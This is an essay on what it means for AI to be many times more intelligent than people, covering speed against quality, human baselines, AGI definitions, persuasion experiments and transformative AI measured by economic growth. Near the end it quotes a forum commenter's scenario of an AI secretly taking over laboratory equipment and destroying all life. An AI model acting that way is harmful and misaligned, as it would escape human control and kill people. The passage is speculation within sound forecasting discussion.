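Others in the discussion think that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them did some of the first simple experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and found that each later experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. In Jones's equation, β represents this growing difficulty. The two explanations are hard to separate because the number of scientists and the stock of past discoveries grew together for two centuries. The lists may also mislead, since compilers tend to choose a few highlights from each period, however much happened in it. So this evidence doesn't show that λ is near zero.

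Past data on human scientists may also be a poor guide to copies of an AI system. Second Thoughts points out that AI copies might share memories directly, and that a team short of some expertise could clone the member who has it. Both would raise λ. But a thousand copies of one model may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower it.

Speed avoids this problem, because a researcher who works a thousand times as fast doesn't duplicate their own work. "A thousand times as much AI labour" could mean a thousandfold gain in either speed or numbers. If λ is 0.5 and nothing has to wait for the outside world, the gain in speed produces a thousand times as much progress, while the gain in numbers produces about 32 times as much.

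### A mind that is a thousand times better

Quality has no comparable factor. By Bostrom's account, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, and it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do. *Superintelligence 5* says it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor", partly because a system's thinking can improve in different ways.

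Writers on the subject look instead for tasks that no number of lesser minds could do. Bostrom's examples include animals that never reach human abilities even after intensive training. The number of chimpanzees needed to match one person depends on the task. It may be less than one for pulling a rope, but no number of chimpanzees could draw up a contract.

With paper and enough time, a person could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, including the program of a quality superintelligence. Some people conclude that humans have no such limits and that the machine would only be faster. But a 14-billion-parameter model uses 28 billion operations to produce a single token, which would take a person almost 900 years at one operation a second. The person also wouldn't have to understand anything about the problem the program was solving.

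The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls "direct reach", because each is good at different tasks. He thinks their "indirect reach" may be the same, since each form could eventually create the others. For example, a very fast mind of ordinary quality could spend centuries of its own time designing a better one.

### When a thousandfold gain achieves little

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. If the error in a forecast doubles every *T* days, an initial error of *e*₀ reaches the largest tolerable error, *E*, after

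$$t = T \log_2\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right)$$

Suppose the error starts at 0.1 degrees, doubles every two days, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches 3 degrees. The forecast is then good for almost ten days. Measurements a thousand times as precise reduce the initial error to 0.0001 degrees, which adds about ten doublings, or 20 days. A thousandfold gain in precision therefore makes the forecast only about three times as long. To make it a thousand times as long, about 27 years, forecasters would need to improve their measurements by a factor with more than 1,400 digits. In the real atmosphere, the gain would probably be even smaller, because very small errors tend to double faster than large ones.

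Thinking harder cannot replace the missing measurements. Sotala describes a general argument that others have made against the idea of very powerful AI. According to this argument, more intelligence is of little benefit past a certain point, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially the further ahead one looks. The same limit may apply to predictions about human societies.

A more intelligent system might still get around limits to prediction by working out where to put new weather stations, or by arranging things so that it doesn't need the forecast. A farmer with a greenhouse cares less about next month's frost, and a pilot who keeps correcting the course doesn't have to predict every gust. Sotala replies that limits to prediction exist but that nothing shows people are close to them.

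He also reports research on which professions produce real expertise. Chess masters, weather forecasters and accountants perform well, while stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. In some fields, experienced practitioners are not much better than novices. The psychologist James Shanteau, who drew up the list, attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster, for example, makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right.

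How much a far more capable machine could improve predictions depends on why the feedback is poor. A parole officer's predictions may fail because nobody tells the officer what happened to most of the prisoners, in which case a system with complete records could do much better. But a thousandfold gain might achieve almost nothing if the predictions fail because a prisoner's future depends on chance meetings years later.

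### When a small gain achieves a lot

Second Thoughts illustrates the opposite case with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? One can add up its trips, which are 12 miles, 2.4 miles, 0.48 miles and so on forever, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. That one idea lets someone who can't sum an infinite series solve in seconds a problem they might otherwise not solve at all.

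In a large project, such differences multiply. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each step, needs four times as long. If a project had ten layers like this, from the overall plan down to the smallest detail, someone twice as good at every layer would be 1,024 times as fast. Gains multiply this neatly in few projects, but the arithmetic is the reverse of the weather forecast's, where a thousandfold gain turns into ten steps of a fixed size.

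The jump on FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6%, was similar. GPT-5 came out a month after the 5% result, and GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by only about 70% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Problems that almost every model had failed became routine after a smaller general improvement than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Second Thoughts leaves open which pattern fits AI research. A superintelligent AI might be three times as productive as people if progress comes from a long series of small successes, or a thousand times as productive if people are constantly missing breakthroughs they could have found in existing data.

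### How much room is there above people?

In some tasks the best possible performance is easy to reach. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine can do better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a voice-controlled application that has to recognise only a fixed set of commands, and so gains nothing from a model that is better at rare words. Multiplication is at the other extreme, since computers beat people by an astronomical factor. *Second Thoughts* puts chess in between, and suggests that the advantage may shrink as problems become more open-ended.

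Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They think many important tasks leave little room to improve on human performance, because much of the error comes from chance and trained people are already close to the best possible. They consider chess an exception. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

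In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from extra pilots. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. His answers include the time that experiments take, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human institutions, and the laws of physics. He finds it implausible that these would leave AI with little to add. He imagines millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and expects them to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speedup, the same as for a project in which a tenth of the work cannot be accelerated.

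A commenter on the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stay near the level of the best humans for those years. Amodei accepts in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but he expects a smaller effect than people imagine, again because of diminishing returns to intelligence. This only partly answers the objection, because diminishing returns could slow the improvement of AI but don't explain why it should slow near the human level.

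Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes there is no such human ceiling, and points to specific tasks in which machines already outperform people. These examples support the assumption for those tasks but are weaker evidence for open-ended ones. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) treats the matter as open. There is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to think the limit is far beyond it.

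Ord lists several ceilings that could stop the growth of AI capability, and they would stop it at very different heights.

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- Resources are finite, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below what could be done with the same computation.
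- Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has put into words.
- The first systems to improve themselves may have flaws that stop the process early.

Resource limits are far off. The sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, enough for four successive thousandfold increases in energy use. A lack of training data could limit AI much sooner, and might keep it below human level at some skills. Ord therefore warns against assuming that a self-improving AI will stop improving only when it reaches perfect rationality.

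### Testing the ceiling on persuasion

Persuasion is one of the few tasks for which someone predicted a ceiling near human performance and researchers have since looked for that ceiling. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team came mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI.

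In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model who tried to change their mind, without being told which it was. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. The researchers compared each effect with that of a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

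The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

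| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, 1.6 times as far as the debaters did before coaching. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than AI's.

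In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This ratio is imprecise because the true figure for the canvassers could be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

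*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The experiments are strong evidence that trained people were not close to the limit of persuasion by text. But they don't quite test the prediction about persuasion, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving away part of a small bonus isn't seriously acting against one's own interests. A reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, suggested that persuading people to do that might be different because they notice when someone is getting in the way of their goals, and they adapt. A single conversation with a stranger gives them little time to do so. The experiments also don't test the prediction about geopolitical forecasting.

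Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of AI's advantage. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers restricted AI to about the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. In Bostrom's terms, AI was superhuman in speed, but there was no sign that it was superhuman in quality.

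The researchers think speed matters because it lets AI make more factual claims. The number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. But this doesn't fully explain the effect of speed, because the slowed-down AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with four or five for the coached debaters, and was no more persuasive than they were.

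These results allow a rough comparison of writing speed and persuasive effect. AI wrote more than 500 times as fast as the debaters did before coaching, but it made only about 12 times as many claims (37 per conversation, compared with three) because participants still needed time to read and reply. Its effect on their opinions was 1.6 times as large. Five to ten months later, only 1.9 points of AI's original 12.9-point effect remained, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

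A thousandfold increase in claims would probably have a similar result. Increasing the number of claims from the slowed-down AI's 12 to the usual 37 added 4.2 points, and persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that continued, a thousand times as many claims would add about 26 points. But the AI would have to make 37,000 claims, and a participant who spent five seconds on each would be reading for more than 50 hours.

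## Compared with which humans is a machine's intelligence measured?

In the persuasion experiments, AI changed people's opinions 2.7 times as much as ordinary members of the public did, but only 1.4 times as much as the coached debaters did. Any claim that a machine is so many times better than "humans" therefore depends on whether it is compared with the median adult, a skilled professional, the best person in each field, an organisation or humanity as a whole.

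### One person, an organisation and humanity

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) graphs machine intelligence rising past several human levels. Its human baseline is a representative adult who can use the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. Its civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and strong superintelligence lies vastly above it.

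If intelligence adds up across people, as hours of work do, a machine a thousand times as intelligent as one adult has the combined intelligence of a thousand adults, about the staff of a mid-sized organisation.

| Comparison point | Number of people | A thousand times as much |
|---|---|---|
| One adult | 1 | 1,000 people |
| A mid-sized organisation | 1,000 | 1 million people |
| Humanity | 8 billion | 8 trillion people |

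A machine a thousand times as intelligent as one person would be at only one eight-millionth of the civilisation baseline of eight billion people. Two more thousandfold gains would make it equal to a billion people, and it would still need an eightfold gain to match humanity.

The gap between one person and all of humanity is smaller if each additional person contributes less than the one before. In Jones's research equation, *N* people make progress *N*^λ times as fast as one person. If all eight billion people worked on one problem and λ were 0.5, they would be about 90,000 times as productive as one person. If λ were 0.25, they would be only about 300 times as productive, and a machine a thousand times as productive as one person would outproduce everyone alive by more than three to one. Chess strength does not add up across people, and a single world champion is a thousand times as strong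 as a club player.

Bostrom fixed his lines at the level of 2014, so they are horizontal, but people keep getting better tools and institutions. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 5*, describes another point on his graph, the "crossover", as the level where most of the inputs to further growth in intelligence come from the AI itself. If people get better at improving AI, the crossover moves up while strong superintelligence stays where it was. An AI could then become vastly more capable than the humanity of 2014 while people still did most of the work of improving it.

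### Percentiles of adults

Most published definitions compare AI with individuals. They usually define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this description leaves open which tasks and which people, and uses percentiles to specify which people.

| Level | Required performance |
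|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes a large difference for rare skills. If 2% of adults can program, a system that equals the median programmer is better than 99% of all adults, because it beats the 98% who can't program and half of the rest. The system is rated Competent, but would be rated Exceptional if it were compared with all adults.

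Morris and colleagues sometimes depart from their own comparison group. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which is a much lower standard than the 90th percentile of people who can draw. They also roughly match one definition of AGI, a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can do, to Competent (the 50th percentile). They think the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional (the 99th percentile). Two forecasters could therefore give different dates for AGI because they have different percentiles in mind.

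A percentile is a rank, so none of these levels can express a factor of a thousand. A chess engine that barely beats the world champion and one that is a thousand times as strong as the champion are both Superhuman. The top level also includes tasks that no human can do, such as communicating with animals. Humans score zero on those tasks, so any success by a machine is infinitely better.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with "Levels of AGI", instead proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and would report the percentage of the sample that a system beats on each.

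A system above the median on all ten faculties would be much better rounded than a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores are normally distributed and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, about one adult in eleven would be. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, a level that about one adult in 100,000 would reach under the same assumptions. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

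Comparing a machine with the best person in each field is stricter still. I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing, wrote in 1965 of a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. No human has been the best chess player, chemist, translator and lawyer at once, so a machine that only equalled the best person in each field would be far more capable overall than any individual.

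### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that person's. Its score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of research on how test scores correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

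| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

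The scale only measures how far a system falls short of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a system that proved new theorems every day would score no higher in that subject. The maximum total score is 100%, which is 1.75 times GPT-5's.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the one by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for specifying its comparison group precisely. That seems too generous. They say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not merely someone with a college degree. Many graduates would probably score below 100%, and so fail to qualify as generally intelligent, because the tests include calculus, musical rhythm and the Congress of Vienna.

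The total also depends on the kind of average used. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to store any new memories, which would severely limit its usefulness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this with the geometric mean, which penalises weak spots. On general knowledge, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks in the same four subjects, but in culture GPT-4 got zero and GPT-5 got half marks. GPT-5 is therefore about 1.1 times as good by the ordinary average (90 against 80), but about 14 times as good by the geometric mean (87.1 against 6.3).

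The factor of 14 has no firm basis either, because it depends on what number replaces GPT-4's score of zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so GPT-4's mean comes to 6.3 only if the zero is replaced with about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1, a hundredth of full marks, would give GPT-4 a mean of about 40 and make GPT-5 2.2 times as good.

### The gap between researchers as a unit

The unit of measurement can be the gap between two people instead of a single person. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used such a gap in *Takeoff Forecast* because they needed a definition of superintelligence more exact than "vastly better than people" for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research.

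The starting point is a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can do the job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast. The company using it must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. Together, these give 900 times as much research labour as the human staff could supply if everyone were as good as the best. This nearly thousandfold gain requires no improvement in quality over the best person.

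The next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, keeps the same speed and number of copies and adds quality. To define how much, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the company's best researcher with its median one. Suppose the best is *q* times as skilled as the median. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between them is log *q*. The superintelligent researcher is twice that distance above the best, so

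$$\frac{\text{skill of the AI}}{\text{skill of the best researcher}} = q^2$$

If the best researcher is 10 times as skilled as the median, the AI is 100 times as skilled as the best and 1,000 times as skilled as the median.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also explain the gap as "2 doublings more" than the gap between the best researcher and the median. Two more doublings multiply *q* by four, whereas doubling the logarithmic gap squares *q*, so the two explanations agree only if *q* is 4.

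| Best researcher compared with the median (*q*) | AI compared with the best, two doublings more (4*q*) | AI compared with the best, twice the logarithmic gap (*q*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 4 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| 10 times | 40 times | 100 times |
| 32 times | 128 times | about 1,000 times |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later version of the forecast, calls the gap "2x greater", which fits the last column better. On that reading, a superintelligent researcher is a thousand times as skilled as the best human only if the best human is about 32 times as skilled as the median.

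The unit is useful because it applies to one kind of work and because a company could, in principle, estimate *q* from its own staff before building the AI. But it requires measuring skill on a ratio scale, since twice a logarithmic gap means nothing if researchers can only be ranked. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "skill" to mean ability at the relevant cognitive tasks, or the value of a researcher's labour, rather than output, which also depends on how much computing power the researcher gets. Separating skill from output would be difficult because good researchers often get the most computing power.

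The gap also depends on how many people are employed. Suppose two companies hire from the same pool, in which the logarithm of research skill is normally distributed, and one employs 100 researchers while the other employs 10,000. The best researcher is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the median in the smaller company and about 3.9 in the larger one. If the best in the smaller company is 10 times as skilled as the median, the best in the larger one is about 34 times as skilled as the median. A superintelligent researcher would then have to be 100 times as skilled as the best person in the smaller company, but nearly 1,200 times as skilled as the best person in the larger one.

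For general superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the best professional with the median professional in the whole field, rather than in a single company. AI companies hire selectively, so the gap between best and median should be wider across the field. If *q* is 10 inside the company and 100 across the field, the required lead over the best human rises from 100 times to 10,000 times. The forecast also depends on converting research skill into ability at every other cognitive task, a step that AI Futures Project calls "very rough".

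Superintelligence by this definition may be only slightly better than the best people if the distance between the village idiot and Einstein is as small as Yudkowsky thinks, but it is far beyond anyone alive if the human range is wide.

### Time, tools, cost and test-takers

After choosing a person for comparison, a forecaster must also specify the conditions, because limits on speed and length were enough to remove AI's lead in persuasion. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They would also report speed, because a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours to produce an equally good fix.

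Tools are harder to equalise. A modern AI system consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model instructions, memory and access to other programs. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, since outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that the same model seems more intelligent in a better harness, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

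The person's tools matter just as much. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing it with someone who drives without any modern safety equipment would be little help in judging whether it is safe enough, because real drivers have that equipment. But if people may use any tool, they may also use the AI they are being compared with. Someone who copies the machine's answers gets the same score as the machine, so the machine would be rated only one times as intelligent as that person.

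*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a similar gap in the well-educated adult standard, which doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. An employee who finds and finishes a job alone is worth more than one who needs instructions at every step, even if both do equally well on a test.

A difference in cost alone can produce a factor of a thousand. If a person charges £500 for a report and an AI writes one just as good for 50p, the AI costs a thousandth as much but is no better at writing reports. Kokotajlo and Lifland include a cost limit in their definition of a superhuman coder, an AI that programs at least as well as a company's best programmer. The company must be able to run all its copies of the AI with 5% of its computing budget.

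The choice of test-takers can change the result even when everyone works under the same conditions. ARC-AGI-2, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in 2025, is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People averaged 60%, but each task was solved by at least two people. "Human level" could therefore mean 60%, the average score, or 100%, the share of tasks that people can solve. A system that scored 80% would be above human level by the first standard and below it by the second.

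The 100% describes a group rather than any one person, and a group's result depends on its size. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving any task, independently of the others. If five people try each task, about 91% of the tasks will be solved by at least two of them. If ten people try each task, that rises to 99.8%. Real people tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so adding people raises the result less than this, but a larger group will still look more capable.

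A thousandfold improvement also looks very different against the two standards. A score of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 of a correct answer. A system with a thousand times those odds would score 99.93%, far above the average test-taker but barely below the group's 100%, which no system could exceed.

### Why use a human standard?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to any human standard, however carefully specified. They call human-level intelligence "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled". It shifts because people revise it when machines succeed, as they did after machines mastered chess, once considered a sign of the highest intelligence. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. It may be unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, so they could equally well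 be the standard.

They add that people are an odd standard. We learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, we can hold very little in working memory, and we read and calculate slowly. Few of our plans would work in the deep sea or interstellar space.

Researchers can choose the tasks, test-takers, conditions and year before testing any machine, as Bostrom did when he fixed his baselines at 2014. This prevents anyone from raising the standard afterwards, but the standard remains vague.

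The objection that using humans as the standard is unprincipled is strong against anyone who wants a universal unit of intelligence, since no species is the natural unit. It is much weaker against forecasts about human work. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. Second Thoughts uses "intermediate superintelligence" for AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. Testing whether AI meets either definition requires comparing it with people, and the performance of apes or dolphins would be irrelevant.

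These forecasts also suggest comparing a machine with whoever would otherwise do the work, using their usual tools and at their usual cost. A publisher should compare a translation system with the professional translator it would hire, while a tourist should compare it with a phrasebook. The system might be only slightly better than the translator but hundreds of times as fast as looking up each word. A hospital with a specialist can measure how much more accurate an AI is than that specialist. If a clinic can't find a doctor, its alternative is no diagnosis, so there is no human score to multiply by a thousand.

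## By what comparison is AI called transformative?

Defining advanced AI by its effect on the world avoids having to choose which people to compare it with, on which tasks and under what working conditions. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that was about to make the risks of AI a priority. He started from the largest changes in history because he wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply.

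This definition doesn't require a unit of intelligence, a zero point or a human baseline. A transformative system could lack consciousness, emotions and many human abilities. Karnofsky imagines one that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. If it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, it would be transformative even if it could not drive a car. But someone still has to decide which changes are comparable to the industrial revolution.

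### Electricity or the industrial revolution?

According to Open Philanthropy, most people who read the definition misunderstood it because it sounds like the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase usually applied to much smaller changes. To show how large a change it meant, the organisation charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

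Other writers mean something smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four published definitions of transformative AI. The loosest covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which already includes ordinary chatbots. The paper proposes three levels instead.

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
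|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same, but enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

At every level, the change must be practically irreversible. A society that tried to give up electricity, for example, would very likely lose many lives. But minor changes can also be irreversible. Typists have used the QWERTY keyboard since the 1870s and are unlikely to switch, although many people consider it a poor design. The levels therefore differ in how broad and extreme the change is.

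Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "*radically* transformative AI." Someone who predicts transformative AI by 2035, meaning change comparable to that from electricity, may expect the same events as someone who rejects the prediction because they mean change comparable to the industrial revolution. The levels are also only a ranking, so they don't measure how many times more transformative the industrial revolution was than electricity.

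The top level can't be compared to any single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that even the steam engine caused the industrial revolution by itself, and past changes of this size seem to have come from clusters of technologies. AI may be such a cluster, with separate systems for language, vision and robotics. In that case, a transformation might happen without any one system that people could call the transformative AI.

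### Growth as a measure of transformation

Economic growth rates can quantify these transitions. The economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). Three modes of growth fit the estimates well: hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson's earlier note, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gives the present doubling time as 15 years. Multiplying that by a hundred gives a rough doubling time for farming, and multiplying by a hundred again gives one for hunting. Dividing 15 years by a hundred gives a rough doubling time for a possible fourth mode.

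| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 150,000 years | 0.0005% | 1.5 million years |
| Farming | 1,500 years | 0.05% | 15,000 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 150 years |
| A fourth mode, if the jump is the same size | 55 days | about 10,000% | 18 months |

The transitions from foraging to farming and from farming to industry each multiplied the economic growth rate by about a hundred, so industrial economies grow about ten thousand times as fast as foraging economies did. Human brains were much the same in the last foraging societies as in the first factories. Tools, institutions and larger populations can therefore greatly speed up growth with little change in individual minds, so a forecaster can't infer from the size of a transformation how many times more intelligent the AI must be.

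Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" a fourth mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. His 1998 note gives a wider range, from one month to four years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls his 2000 paper the main attempt to explore whether such a mode could occur. The forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones, and there have been only two.

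David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, describes the same history as one long acceleration, in which the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. If he is right, the two revolutions may be parts of one rising curve rather than the starts of separate modes. The data may never settle this. A researcher who has modelled long-run growth writes, in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

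A simple threshold avoids the dispute over modes. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson (2021) calls growth explosive if the world economy grows by 30% a year. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so the threshold is about ten times that rate, a smaller jump than either of Hanson's. At 30% a year, the economy would double about every 2.6 years, within the range in Hanson's 1998 note. Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report described by Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI itself by growth of 20 to 30% a year.

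If the economy grows by a fraction *g* each year, the number of years it needs to become a thousand times as large is

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln (1+g)}$$

An economy growing 2% a year takes about 350 years to become a thousand times as large, and one growing 3% a year takes about 234. At 20% growth it takes 38 years, and at 30% it takes 26.

Economic output has a true zero, so a thousandfold increase in output has a clearer meaning than a thousandfold increase in intelligence. But it could take different forms, because gross world product is the number of people multiplied by their average income, as Open Philanthropy explains. Gross world product was $74 trillion in 2019, or nearly $10,000 per person. A thousandfold increase could mean the same number of people with nearly $10 million a year each, or a thousand times as many people who are no richer than today.

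### When capability and growth come apart

Growth can lag far behind the technology that causes it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies such as electricity often raise productivity only after much improvement and many complementary inventions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also leaves open how strongly governments will regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks will limit production. Suppose two countries have the same AI system, and one bans it from hospitals, courts and factories. If transformative AI is defined by its effect, the system could be transformative only in the other country.

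Open Philanthropy answers that AI developments may lock in a transformation long before most of it happens. The eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, though most of it came later. Early lock-in matters to a grantmaker that wants to act before the outcome is fixed. But counting a transformation from the point of lock-in removes much of the definition's appeal, because an effect is easier to observe than intelligence only after it has happened, and nobody in 1810 could have checked whether the transformation was locked in.

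Output statistics can also miss large changes. They weight each product by its price, and a technology that transforms a product may make it almost free. Suppose people spend $1 of every $100 on medical advice. AI then makes the advice a thousand times cheaper, and people use a thousand times as much, so they still spend $1. At the old prices, output has risen from $100 to $1,099, an elevenfold increase. At the new prices, the original amount of advice is worth a tenth of a cent, so output has risen from about $99 to $100, or 1%. Statisticians usually combine old and new prices and get a figure between these two.

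A commenter on the forum post *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* suggests that an AI could quietly take over laboratory equipment, build self-replicating machines and destroy all life within weeks. This would be a larger transition than the industrial revolution, but it might involve no economic growth.

A system also doesn't have to match human abilities to be transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think existing AI could permanently change policing and privacy if governments used it widely for surveillance. They place this at their lowest level of transformation, but note that the effects could be much broader if surveillance made authoritarian rule hard to overthrow.

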